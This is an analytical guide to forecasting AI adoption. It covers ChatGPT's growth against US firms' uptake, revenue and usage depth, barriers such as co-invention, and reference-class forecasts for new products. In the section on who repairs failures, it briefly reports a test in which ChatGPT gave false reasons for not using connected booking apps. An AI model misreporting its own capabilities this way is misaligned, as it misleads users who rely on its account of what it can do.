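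Both projections would have missed the jump in September. ChatGPT took more than five months to go from 900 million to a billion, then seems to have gained 200 million in about seven weeks. Students going back to school could explain some of this, and so could a change in what OpenAI counts. The News in Data notes that OpenAI called the September figure "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which might include products other than ChatGPT. However, Sacra quotes Adam Fry, ChatGPT's consumer product lead, giving 1.2 billion for ChatGPT itself on 2 November.

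Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* adds that, in a 2025 study, OpenAI identified logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie. One person with two devices could therefore be counted twice, and it is unclear when OpenAI began including logged-out visitors in its public figures. If double counting became more common in 2026, some of the reported growth comes from duplicates rather than adoption.

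### Firms against ChatGPT, step by step

The calculation for US firms starts from the Census figures that Kent Applied tabulates.

1. Find the exact dates. The share was 17.3% for the two weeks ending 16 November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks ending 4 October 2026. These dates are 322 days apart, or 0.882 years.
2. Convert each share to a logit, assuming a ceiling of 100%. The first is ln(17.3 / 82.7) = −1.565 and the second is ln(24.6 / 75.4) = −1.120.
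3. Divide the rise, about 0.444, by 0.882 years. The slope is 0.50 a year.

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users on 27 February 2026 and 1.2 billion on 2 November, 248 days or 0.679 years later. With a ceiling of 5 billion, which is most of the world's internet users, the logits are ln(0.9 / 4.1) = −1.516 and ln(1.2 / 3.8) = −1.153. The logit rises by about 0.364, so the slope is 0.54 per year. With a ceiling of 2 billion, the same user counts give a slope of 0.89 per year.

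The end date also matters, because OpenAI announced the same round number three times. It gave 1.2 billion in late September and again in November. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report of 3 December based on Bloomberg, gives the figure as "more than" 1.2 billion.

| Ceiling for ChatGPT | Slope to 29 September | Slope to 2 November | Slope to 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
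| 5 billion | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 8 billion | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Firms' slope of 0.50 is lower than ChatGPT's in some of these cells and higher in others. With the November date, ChatGPT grows faster if its ceiling is below about 6.5 billion. But the 0.50 assumes that all firms will eventually use AI, which is generous. If only 60% ever do, their slope is 0.61, and ChatGPT grows faster only if its ceiling is below 3.4 billion. The ranking therefore depends on the ceilings for ChatGPT and for firms, and nobody knows either one.

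The two calculations also cover different months. If we use only the Census data since late February, and average six surveys at each end to reduce noise, the firms' slope rises to 0.55, almost the same as ChatGPT's 0.54.

Even a clear difference in growth rates would have been hard to interpret, because one series covers US firms and the other covers accounts worldwide. The Real-Time Population Survey allows a better comparison, because it measures use at work and outside work among the same Americans. With ceilings of 100%, the growth it found in the year to November 2025 gives a slope of 0.42 for both. A lower ceiling for work seems reasonable, since chatbots are of little use in some jobs, and it would make the slope for work steeper. The survey covers individuals, so it can't show how fast companies sign contracts, but it doesn't support the idea that people adopt AI more slowly at work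 than at home.

### Why revenue growth needs taking apart

Revenue is the number of adopters multiplied by spending per adopter, so its log growth rate is the sum of their log growth rates. Revenue can therefore grow quickly while the number of adopters barely changes. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that its revenue was growing four times faster than that of companies such as Alphabet and Meta had at the same stage. Even if that is accurate, OpenAI's products may not have been spreading four times faster.

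Sacra reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, a pace of 91% a year. Between late February and August, ChatGPT's weekly users grew at about 26% a year. The periods don't match exactly, but revenue per weekly user must have been growing at roughly 50% a year. That ratio isn't a price anyone pays, because more than half of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses, and some of it is for software that calls OpenAI's models directly, with no ChatGPT user involved.

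The number of people paying for a product can also grow faster than the number using it. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users in February. By December, more than 100 million people were paying, according to DoNews. The number paying therefore rose by about 70% if the new figure includes business users, or doubled if it doesn't, while weekly users grew by a third. Existing users also do more over time. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, found that people on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. Messages, like revenue, can keep growing after a product has stopped gaining adopters.

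Comparisons of two companies' revenue also depend on how each company records its sales. Sacra points out that Anthropic records everything customers pay through cloud partners, while OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales.

### Was ChatGPT faster than Facebook or the internet?

In the same March announcement, OpenAI said it was the fastest technology platform to reach 10 million and 100 million users, and would soon be the fastest to reach a billion weekly users. The Information reported that it reached that milestone later than planned. According to The News in Data, ChatGPT took 44 months from launch to reach a billion users, compared with 49 for TikTok, 92 for Instagram and 103 for Facebook.

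Some of that lead comes from the choice of launch date. Facebook's 103 months start in February 2004, when only Harvard students could join, whereas anyone in a supported country could try ChatGPT on its first day. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), an AFP story, gives Facebook's time as six years, which fits a count from September 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public.

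The number of people online also grew, from roughly 2.5 billion when Facebook reached a billion users in 2012 to about 6 billion now. ChatGPT's first billion users were therefore about a sixth of the people online. Facebook reached that share in about September 2009, 67 months after its Harvard launch, when it had 300 million users.

Counting monthly instead of weekly users favours ChatGPT, because everyone who uses a product in a given week also counts for that month. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026, so it passed a billion on Facebook's measure by its 42nd month at the latest. After these corrections, ChatGPT still looks faster than Facebook, but by a factor of about one and a half. Free access doesn't explain the difference, since Facebook was also free.

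Meta AI, however, reached a billion monthly users faster than ChatGPT. By the companies' own figures, Meta AI took 20 months and Google's Gemini took about 41. Meta put its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram, and Google put Gemini on Android phones, so both could reach an enormous existing audience. Companies also count users generously. In May, Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while Sensor Tower estimated 662 million.

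Comparisons with the internet are harder because the internet has no launch date. Counting from 1995, when the US network opened fully to commercial traffic, it took about five years for half of American adults to get online. Generative AI reached half of the people in the Real-Time Population Survey three years after ChatGPT's release. So AI adoption was probably faster. But an American in 1995 typically had to buy a computer and pay for a connection first, and by 2022 nearly everyone already had a device that could run a chatbot. AI's faster adoption therefore reflects decades of earlier investment as well as its appeal. This makes the comparison a poor basis for forecasting the adoption of an AI product that needs new hardware, or a business product that needs months of work on a company's databases.

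Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* makes a similar comparison with smartphones. Eight years after the first iPhone, 68% of US consumers had a smartphone as their main mobile phone. Three years after ChatGPT's release, 38% of US online adults had used generative AI. Forrester calls this similar growth and expects AI to pull ahead. These two figures can't support either claim, because they cover different lengths of time and because making a smartphone your main phone is a much bigger commitment than trying a chatbot once. A better comparison would use smartphone ownership three years after the first iPhone. Forrester may still be right, because AI is usually free and comes built into other products.

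### Checking a published comparison

A reader can test most claims that one product or segment is spreading faster than another with these questions.

- Do both sides count the same unit? If one side counts people and the other counts firms, look for a version weighted by employment, such as the one in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.
- Are the curves lined up by launch date or by calendar date? Launch dates suit a forecast for a new product, because they show how far earlier products had got at the same age. Calendar dates suit a question about who is growing faster now, since both segments then face the same prices and the same new models. Mixing the two makes an older product look slow merely because it has used up its early growth.
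- Is the difference bigger than the sampling error? In Kent Applied's table, healthcare's lead over all US businesses widened from 0.8 to 3.0 points between the first survey and the one for early October 2026. Averaged over twelve weeks at each end, the lead narrowed from 2.9 to 1.8. The U.S. Census Bureau itself found no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026, so a growth rate for small firms over those months would mean very little.
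- Would a slightly different start date change the answer? The firms' slope up to 4 October is 0.49 if it starts from the survey ending 25 January 2026 and 0.66 if it starts from the next one, two weeks later.
- Did the source change its definition along the way? A jump that coincides with a new survey question, or a new phrase in a press release, needs an explanation before it goes into a growth rate.
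- Does the ranking survive a second measure and a different ceiling? If percentage growth and percentage points disagree, calculate the logit slope with a low ceiling and a high one. If those disagree too, as they do for ChatGPT and US firms, the data don't show which is faster.

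## Find what sets the pace in each segment

Two products can grow at the same rate for different reasons, and a forecaster needs to know those reasons to judge whether the growth will last. A cause can affect when adoption starts, how fast it spreads, the level it eventually reaches, or how much adopters use the product. In Griliches's study of corn, the supply of seed determined when adoption started, and farmers' profits mostly determined how fast it spread.

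Forecasters can easily apply a cause to the wrong part of the adoption curve. If security reviews delay every company by six months, the curve shifts six months later but still reaches the same height. A forecaster who lowers the ceiling because of those reviews will have a larger error each year.

### Who decides and what a trial costs

Most consumers decide alone and on the spot, but companies vary widely in how they decide. Two telephone surveys for the UK government give the most detail. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) covers 3,500 businesses with at least five employees, surveyed in early 2025. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), published in October 2026, covers 3,503 businesses interviewed between January and April. According to Ingham's *Nearly half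 of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026), the share of businesses using AI doubled from 16% in the first survey to 32% in the second.

In follow-up interviews for the first survey, small firms often described informal trial and error, while mid-sized and large ones were more likely to calculate a return on investment. One very small company called its process "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary". A manager at a mid-sized hotel or catering business said the owner would be more likely to approve a £50,000 purchase if it saved £100,000 within two years.

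Among UK adopters in 2025, 71% said they had considered AI for about a year before deploying it, and 16% had taken two years or more. The survey asked for the nearest year, and one year is the shortest answer it reports, so the 71% could include firms that took two months. If every firm waited a year, the adoption curve would start a year later but rise just as fast. Waits that range from a month to three years make the curve rise more slowly, because firms that become interested at the same time then adopt at different times.

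Formal decisions don't seem to hold large firms back overall. In the 2025 survey, 36% of large businesses used AI, against 14% of those with five to nine employees. Some of this is arithmetic, since a large firm has more people who might start using AI. If each employee independently had a 2% chance of introducing it, 18% of ten-person firms would be adopters, and so would 99% of firms with 250 staff. The actual difference is far smaller. Either one enthusiast isn't enough to make a large firm an adopter, or the manager who answered the phone didn't know about the enthusiast. (DSIT acknowledges that its survey can't detect AI that staff use unofficially.)

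Authority decisions affect the start of use more than its depth, because employees still choose how much to use a product that their company has ordered.

The cost of a trial mostly affects when adoption starts and how fast it spreads. It is low for many small firms as well as for consumers. In 2025, 71% of the UK firms that used AI for language and text had bought a ready-made product, and only 14% had developed or adapted their own. Firms expected to take longer to adopt agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Of the firms planning to adopt language tools, 48% expected to do so within a year, compared with 24% of those planning to adopt agentic AI. These groups had only 150 and 50 firms, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

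Annual budgets slow AI adoption less than one might expect, at least in small firms. DSIT asked 104 businesses that planned to adopt AI within a year how much they had budgeted for it. Nearly half had set no specific amount, a quarter didn't know, and 2% had set aside more than £100,000. Budgets probably matter more for large deployments, where purchases may cluster around the start of a financial year and make the adoption curve rise in steps.

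Contracts mainly affect switching between suppliers, so they matter when forecasting a single product but hardly at all when forecasting AI as a whole. A firm on a twelve-month contract that decides at a random moment to change supplier will wait six months on average, though it may be able to avoid the delay by adding a second supplier before dropping the first. More than half of the AI buyers among Ramp's customers were already paying both OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026.

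### Data, liability and old software

When DSIT's interviewers asked about deploying AI safely, businesses most often mentioned data security and the accuracy of results. Most said their concerns hadn't prevented or delayed deployment. This suggests security worries do little to slow the average firm, though it's weaker evidence about firms with unusually sensitive data.

Firms rate some less common barriers as more serious than the ones they cite most often. In 2025, they most often cited a lack of identified need and a lack of skills. But 80% of the firms that cited ethical concerns rated them as significant, compared with 76% for high costs and 72% for unclear regulation. A barrier of this kind could keep adoption low in a particular segment, such as clinics or law firms, while barely affecting the national average.

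Consumers risk little by asking a chatbot a question, but letting an agent spend money means giving it access to a payment card and accepting that it may buy the wrong thing. Liability therefore limits how many people will eventually use some consumer features much more than it limits how many will use chatbots in general.

Business and consumer use differ most in their integration with existing systems. Appel and colleagues compared conversations in the Claude chatbot with requests through Claude's API, which lets a company's own software call the model. They classed 77% of the API use as automation, in which the user or program gives the model a task to complete, compared with about 50% of the chatbot use.

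These figures overstate how far businesses have gone in delegating work. Software that calls an API usually has no person waiting to discuss the answer, so a high share of automation is almost inevitable. The 77% is also a share of uses, not the share of firms that have automated anything. Chatbot users are delegating more too. The share of conversations in which they handed over a complete task with little discussion rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months.

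A person using a chatbot can give the model context, meaning the background information it needs, by pasting in a document or explaining the situation. An automated process gets only what the company has arranged to send it, and the company's records may sit in several old systems that don't work together. Appel and colleagues concluded that the cost of modernising data may be a bottleneck for some firms. Such a bottleneck limits how deeply firms use AI and how fast automation spreads, but it doesn't stop them from buying chatbot subscriptions.

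Appel and colleagues also concluded that API customers were only weakly sensitive to price, because the tasks they ran most often tended to be the more expensive ones. But a valuable task can be both popular and expensive, so this doesn't show that a price cut would fail to increase use. Anthropic also has an interest in the finding because it sells access to the API.

### Co-invention

In 1996, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein studied why many companies were slow to replace mainframe computers with networks of smaller machines. The new hardware was already on sale and often cheaper, but much of the cost of switching came from rewriting programs, retraining staff and redesigning procedures. Bresnahan and Greenstein called this work co-invention, because customers had to invent ways to make the seller's technology useful. Companies with the most elaborate mainframe systems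 had the most to redo and tended to switch late.

A consumer has much less to invent than a company does, because a chatbot can answer a student's question on the first day. A company can also buy subscriptions on the first day, so co-invention does little to delay the start of adoption. It mainly affects how deeply companies use AI, but it also affects how fast adoption spreads, because firms can copy a working example they have seen nearby.

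The barriers UK firms reported in 2026 fit this pattern. Ingham lists limited skills, expertise or understanding of use cases as the main obstacle both for firms already using AI (cited by 67%) and for those planning to use it (78%). Among non-adopters, 65% cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return. So limited skills mostly restrict what adopters do with AI, while the lack of a business case keeps other firms from starting.

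Businesses that see no business case for AI now may find one later, so their current share doesn't set a fixed limit on adoption. In 2025, 51% of UK businesses said AI wasn't relevant to them, and a forecaster might have concluded that adoption would never pass 49%. A year later only 38% said so, which would have raised that limit to 62%. Some firms presumably changed their minds after seeing what others were doing with AI.

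Few firms have done the more expensive kind of co-invention. Bharier, Etheridge and Morais (2026), in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, used a British Chambers of Commerce survey of nearly 700 small and medium-sized firms. Over half used AI, mostly through widely available tools such as ChatGPT, but only around one in ten had bespoke systems built for their own operations. (The firms that answer a chamber of commerce may be keener on AI than average, which would explain why the first figure is so much higher than the government's 32%.)

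If co-invention matters, firms that have already invested in organising themselves well should find AI easier to adopt. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) looks for this pattern in the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the centrally managed version that OpenAI sells to organisations. It links accounts opened between January 2024 and March 2026 to the finances of US public companies. All five authors work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, but nobody outside the company could have studied these records without its help.

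Of the kinds of past investment Chatterji and colleagues examined, the strongest predictor of adoption was spending on sales, management and administration, accumulated per employee by 2021. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so AI projects can't have inflated that spending much. Companies with more buildings and machinery per employee were generally less likely to adopt. Both results fit the idea of co-invention, but they also fit the simpler idea that companies with many office workers have more use for a chatbot. When technology and research-heavy companies were left out, the association between adoption and spending on sales, management and administration halved and was no longer statistically significant.

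A field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap shows that finding a good way to use AI can be hard even when everyone has the tool. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 194 pairs of employees half an hour to write a plan, with Microsoft's Copilot assistant available to all of them. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The rest had to discuss the plan on a video call and then ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript.

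The pairs told to use the structured method produced far fewer documents, and the documents were worse. Of 165 participants whose experience Farach and colleagues could classify, 77 couldn't get on a call together, 51 met but didn't use Copilot jointly, and only 37 followed the method as intended. Time of day may also have affected the comparison, because the structured groups worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning. Still, a company that buys a tool and imposes a procedure may have to try several before one works, and its depth of use could stay low in the meantime.

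### The gap between buying and using

Robert Fichman and Chris Kemerer named this problem the assimilation gap in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (1999). The gap at any date is the share of organisations that have acquired a technology minus the share that have deployed it. They measured it for three software technologies and found the widest gap for CASE tools, programs meant to automate parts of software design. Many organisations bought these tools and then barely used them, so a forecaster who looked only at purchases would have thought the technology was succeeding. Fichman and Kemerer expected wide gaps where a technology is hard to learn and where buyers hope it will become more valuable as others adopt it. Both conditions apply to many AI products.

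The share of UK businesses using AI appears to have grown much faster than use within each business. The Office for National Statistics found that the share using at least one AI technology almost tripled between September 2023 and June 2026. The law firm CMS reports in a summary of UK adoption that the average number of AI tools per adopting business rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, and that 10% of adopters used AI extensively. The number of tools is a crude measure of how much a business uses AI, though, because one chatbot can do the work of several older tools.

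Time spent is a better measure. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues regularly used AI, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Executives may not be typical of their staff. In the ChatGPT Enterprise records, executives sent fewer messages than other active users at the same firm, while people early in their careers sent eight or nine more a week than average.

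Chatterji and colleagues tracked depth of use directly by counting tokens, the short pieces of text in which a model writes its answers. The number of tokens ChatGPT wrote for Enterprise customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. For firms that had already adopted by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold. If the June total is 1, the March total is about 7, with about 4 from those existing customers and 3 from newer ones. Existing customers therefore accounted for about half of the increase, which a forecast of customer numbers alone would have missed.

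Tokens are an imperfect measure too. A newer model may answer the same question with more text, so fourfold growth in tokens needn't mean four times as much work. In early 2026, use also accelerated among firms that had joined at different times. Chatterji and colleagues took this as a sign that something affected all customers at once, such as a product improvement. If firms had been gradually learning to use AI, the rise would have been more staggered.

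Large companies are more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise but use it less per employee. The median public company with it had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for companies without it, and companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to be customers. Among customers, larger companies had fewer weekly users, messages and tokens per employee.

The UK survey for 2025 shows the same reversal. On average, 38% of staff used AI at adopting firms with five to nine employees, compared with 20% at large adopters. Part of this difference is automatic, because a single user in a five-person firm is already 20% of its staff. Multiplying these shares by the adoption rates of 14% and 36% implies that about 5% of all staff at the smallest firms used AI, compared with 7% at large ones. Large firms were therefore more than twice as likely to adopt AI, but their staff were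 less than one and a half times as likely to use it.

The assimilation gap can also make businesses look further along than they are when compared with consumers. The usual consumer figure, weekly active users, leaves out everyone who signed up and then stopped using the product, but the usual business figures, licences and paying firms, include buyers who never used it.

### Whether AI has to pay for itself

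Mansfield found that profitable techniques spread faster among companies, so one would expect AI to spread where firms can measure a return. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence and put individual workers' productivity gains at roughly 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive.

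Much less of this shows up in company accounts. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Half of UK adopters in 2026 reported productivity gains, though modest ones. About a quarter had reduced costs, 64% had seen no immediate financial effect, and 9% were paying more.

PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) found that large firms were increasing their AI spending even though they expected to wait five to six years to earn it back. In the 2025 UK interviews, many adopters said they had mainly wanted to keep up with competitors. Someone at a very small transport firm said, "Everyone seems to be using it and everyone is talking about it."

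It seems many firms start using AI because others have, and will decide how much to use it once they see the returns. If the returns disappoint, this year's adoption figures might still look healthy, and the trouble would appear later as cancelled contracts and unused licences. Consumers rarely calculate a return. Most pay nothing, and someone who enjoys a chatbot or finds it handy doesn't have to justify using it to anyone.

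### Habit, leaving and who repairs failures

A consumer can quit a chatbot by not opening it again, but a company that has built AI into its work has to replace whatever the AI was doing, so businesses should start and stop more slowly than consumers. The rate at which users stop affects the ceiling on active use. If a fraction a of non-users start each month and a fraction c of users stop, use settles at a / (a + c) of the population. With 5% of non-users starting each month, use settles at 50% if 5% of users stop and at 83% if only 1% stop.

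MBI Deep Dives made its argument about who repairs failures in response to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling employees that AI agents weren't progressing as fast as he had hoped. Someone at a company has to fix each failure, so the company can keep the uses that save more labour than their repairs require and extend them to more staff. But thousands of consumers may run into the same fault separately and leave without telling anyone.

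Skift's travel-booking test illustrates why consumers might leave. ChatGPT gave plausible but false reasons for not using the connected apps, such as saying that Expedia was not available as a tool. An ordinary customer would have had no reason to doubt this and could easily have switched to another travel site.

MBI Deep Dives also cites Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson thinks businesses care deeply about productivity, while consumers mostly want entertainment. If he is right, better repairs wouldn't help much, because most people don't want an assistant that makes their private lives more efficient.

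Both arguments depend on businesses moving faster than consumers, which is true of spending but not clearly of the number of adopters. ChatGPT's weekly users and the share of US firms using AI had almost the same logit slope for most of 2026, assuming ChatGPT's ceiling is around 5 billion users.

ChatGPT's growth also counts against the idea that consumers give up easily. Its weekly users rose by half in the year to late September 2026, despite its mistakes. But a bad answer in a chat wastes only a few seconds, and the user can rephrase the question or ignore part of the answer, whereas a booking or a purchase has to be right in every detail. So the argument about repairs may well explain why consumers delegate so little to AI, though not how many of them use it.

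The claim about entertainment is somewhat weaker. By December 2026 more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, which isn't mainly an entertainment product. But some of them were surely paying for help with their jobs, and user totals don't show how people use the product. The evidence from Claude is more direct, but its users are less typical. Education made up 12.4% of Claude conversations in August 2025, up from 9.3% eight months earlier, and coding made up 36%.

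If repairs by customers' own staff were driving growth in business use, a firm's use should depend on how long it has had the product. Chatterji and colleagues instead found that firms' use accelerated simultaneously in early 2026, which suggests that improvements by OpenAI mattered more. But most activity in their data was ordinary chat, which needs few repairs, so a study of agents might find something different.

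The two arguments lead to different forecasts for a consumer agent that works reliably. If repairs are the obstacle, use should rise quickly once failures become rare. If consumers mainly want entertainment, use of even a flawless agent for booking hotels or ordering groceries would stay limited. A forecaster who can't tell which argument is right should assign some probability to both outcomes.

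### Why coding tools are an exception

Coding tools are business products, but they have spread more like consumer ones. A developer can often start using one without a company-wide decision, and that personal use can later lead the employer to buy it. A trial takes minutes and rarely does lasting harm, because developers can restore earlier versions of their code.

Coding also avoids much of the usual integration work. Most of the context a model needs is text already stored in the project's files. Programmers can find failures within minutes by running automatic tests, and the person who finds a failure can usually fix it. In an insurance claims department, by contrast, a wrong decision might go unnoticed for months, and the clerk who spots it can't change the software.

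The Claude data are consistent with this. Coding was the largest category of chatbot use in 2025 and made up an even larger share of API use. Between early 2025 and August, the share of conversations about writing new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share about debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Appel and colleagues suggest that the models had become reliable enough for users to spend less time fixing mistakes.

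Coding tools are a poor model for business adoption in general. In the average firm with ChatGPT Enterprise, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11% of weekly active users after six months. The product's growth up to March 2026 came overwhelmingly from tools other than Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A business product is more likely to spread like a coding tool if an employee can try it alone, check the result quickly and undo it.

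### Two features compared

A forecaster can note which part of the forecast each of the same causes affects for any new feature. The table does this for an agent that chooses and buys goods for a consumer, and for an accounting software feature that sorts a small firm's transactions and drafts reminders for unpaid invoices. The entries are judgements and would change with the product's design.

| Cause | Mainly affects | Consumer shopping agent | Feature in accounting software |
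|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Start, speed | Each shopper, again at every purchase | The owner or bookkeeper, unless the vendor turns it on for everyone |
| Cost of trying | Start, speed | No fee, but the first mistake may cost money | Close to zero if the subscription includes it |
| Budgets and contracts | Start, timing of switches | Hardly matter | Matter only if the vendor charges extra |
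| Data security and liability | Ceiling | Shoppers must trust it with a payment card | The vendor already holds the accounts, but the firm answers for errors |
| Integration | Speed, depth | Has to work with many shops' websites | The records are already in the program |
| Co-invention | Depth | Little needed | Some, such as new rules for checking entries |
| Measurable return | Speed, depth | A few minutes saved, which few people count | Hours of bookkeeping and faster payment |
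| Habit and ease of leaving | Ceiling, depth | Familiar shopping apps are a tap away | Staff open the program anyway, and moving the accounts is a chore |
| Who repairs failures | Depth, ceiling | Often nobody, since the shopper gives up | The vendor's support staff or the firm's accountant |

The shopping agent faces more obstacles to adoption, even though it is the consumer product. When adoption starts depends on shops and payment companies cooperating, and how far it spreads depends on trust. Skift's test is the closest evidence on whether such agents work, but it covered only travel and only three apps. If reliability improves, use could grow very fast, since shoppers don't need anyone else's permission. The forecast should give a wide range for how many people will eventually use the agent. It should count repeat buyers, because curiosity could produce many first purchases.

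If the vendor turns on the accounting feature for every customer, they all get access on the release date, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing about use from the number of firms with access. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports a survey of 1,320 UK micro and small businesses, partly backed by the accounting software company Sage. In that survey, 21% of firms used AI regularly and 6% had embedded it in daily work across the business. Those figures cover all kinds of AI, and a feature inside a program that firms already use could do better. But among a million customers, the same rates would mean 210,000 firms using AI regularly and 60,000 using it daily across the business, so the forecaster has to specify which kind of use is being predicted.

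## Forecast a product that has no adoption history

Before launch, a product has no users and no growth rate, so the forecaster has to work from the record of earlier products, from what potential customers say they will do, or from ratings of the product itself. All of these methods produce large errors. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, cite a 1967 study of 16 firms whose sales forecasts for new consumer products were off by 49% on average.

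### Start from a reference class

A reference class is a set of past products similar enough for their record to inform a forecast. Using one takes four steps.

1. Choose the class. Write down the rule for including a product before looking up how any of them did, then include everything that fits the rule.
2. Read off the spread. Find the level each product had reached at the age you are forecasting, and note the median, the extremes and the range covered by the middle half.
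3. Adjust for stated differences. If the new product is free and the old ones weren't, say so, and say how many points the difference is worth.
4. Widen the range. A class of eight products probably doesn't contain the best or the worst possible outcome, and the adjustments in step 3 are guesses.

A simpler method is to pick the one earlier product that looks most like the new one. Goodwin and colleagues tested this on US sales of consumer electronics. They forecast sales of 21 products launched after 1995, including DVD players and smartphones, using the shape of the growth curve from one or more of 23 older products. They measured each error as a percentage of the product's average yearly sales.

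Forecasting from a single older product picked at random gave an average error of 69%. Using the most similar product, judged on thirteen characteristics such as portability and price, gave 65%, a difference that could easily be chance. Averaging the five most similar products reduced the error to 53%, about the same as averaging all 23. For DVD players, the error fell from 113% with the closest match to 16% with five, but averaging made an already poor forecast for personal video recorders worse.

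Even the 53% figure overstates the method's accuracy, because Goodwin and colleagues took each product's eventual market size from its actual sales, which nobody knows at launch. In practice, forecasters should use at least five or six earlier products and not worry too much about which is the closest match.

### Structured analogies and the missing failures

Experts often use analogies to forecast, usually without much method. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) proposes a procedure for using them. Each expert lists past cases that resemble the target, rates how similar each one is, and matches each case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes for the target. An administrator, rather than the expert, then turns these answers into a forecast.

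Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight conflicts, asking experts to predict what the parties would decide. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts collaborate didn't improve accuracy.

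Those experts may have done better partly because they knew more, or because some conflicts had more obvious precedents. Choosing between a few possible decisions also differs from estimating what percentage of households will adopt a product. Still, the procedure takes little effort, and it requires experts to write down the cases they have in mind.

Its main fault when applied to products is that failed ones leave few records. In *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products* (2014), Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva warn that only successful products tend to have a sales history long enough to use. Experts probably also remember successes better than failures.

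Considering only successful products can make typical adoption look much higher than it is. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, provide a rare data set that includes flops. They asked US adults in 2022 which of 65 technologies anyone in their household owned. Ownership ranged from 69% for smart TVs to 0.3% each for self-tying shoes and automatic pot stirrers, and zero for a window-cleaning robot. The median across all 65 technologies was 8.4%, compared with about 33% for the twenty most successful.

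### A class for a consumer feature

Suppose a manufacturer plans a dishwasher that uses a camera and an AI model to choose its own programme, and wants to know what share of US households will own one twelve years after launch. A reasonable rule is to compare it with every AI version of a fixture or appliance that nearly all homes already had, provided the AI version first went on sale in 2010 or later. Eight technologies in Vartanova and colleagues' list fit this rule.

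| Product | First sold | Owned in 2022 | Owned in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart TV | 2010 | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Video doorbell | 2013 | 24.5% | 37.1% |
| Smart lighting | 2012 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Learning thermostat | 2011 | 10.9% | 11.2% |
| Smart refrigerator | 2016 | 7.9% | 11.2% |
| Smart lock | 2013 | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| Smart smoke detector | 2013 | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| Smart oven | 2015 | 4.6% | 5.9% |

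In 2025 these products had a median age of twelve years and a median ownership of 11%. Ownership for the middle half ranged from about 9% to 29%.

The smart TV is the exception because manufacturers now build the software into nearly every set, so people get it whether they want it or not. The forecast for the dishwasher depends most on whether its maker and rivals will do the same. If they put the feature only in expensive models, the other seven products are the better guide, and their median is also 11%. If they put it in every new machine, ownership will depend on how quickly households replace their dishwashers. If a dishwasher lasts twelve years, about 8% of households that own one replace it each year.

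A forecaster who gives the second case a 20% chance might settle on a median of 12% and an 80% range of 4% to 60%. The range is wide because the forecaster doesn't know what the manufacturers will decide. Its low end is below the figure for every product in the class because the survey probably wouldn't have included a product that its makers withdrew after a year.

This class would be a poor guide to a free chatbot feature, which people can try without buying anything. It also covers only ownership, and many smart oven owners presumably don't use the smart features.

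### A class for a business feature

Now take a paid add-on that uses AI to predict which of a firm's customers will pay late. The question is what share of EU firms with ten or more employees will eventually use something of the kind. Eurostat's 2023 survey gives the share of such firms using four older kinds of business technology:

- cloud computing, 45%
- enterprise resource planning, which links records such as accounts, stock and purchasing, 43%
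- customer relationship management, which tracks sales and customer contacts, 26%
- business intelligence, which analyses the firm's data, 15%

All four had been on sale for at least fifteen years, and none had reached half of firms. This is reason enough not to assume a ceiling near 100% for a specialised business product.

The median is about 35%, but the add-on needs good records to work from, so many of its buyers will already have resource planning software. If between a third and a half of the firms with that software took the add-on, adoption would be 14% to 22%. Business intelligence, the closest of the four in purpose, is at the lower end of that range. A forecast of 17%, with an 80% range of 5% to 40%, allows for vendors starting to include the feature at no extra charge.

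The survey also omits failures, such as the CASE tools that organisations bought and then barely used, because statistical offices ask about technologies that are still in use. And the four technologies are so old that their current adoption levels don't help forecast the add-on's first two years.

A forecaster can also use a class to get a starting estimate for a growth curve, then update it as sales come in. Maier and Scherer (2026) do this for electric cars in *Predicting future insurance markets*.

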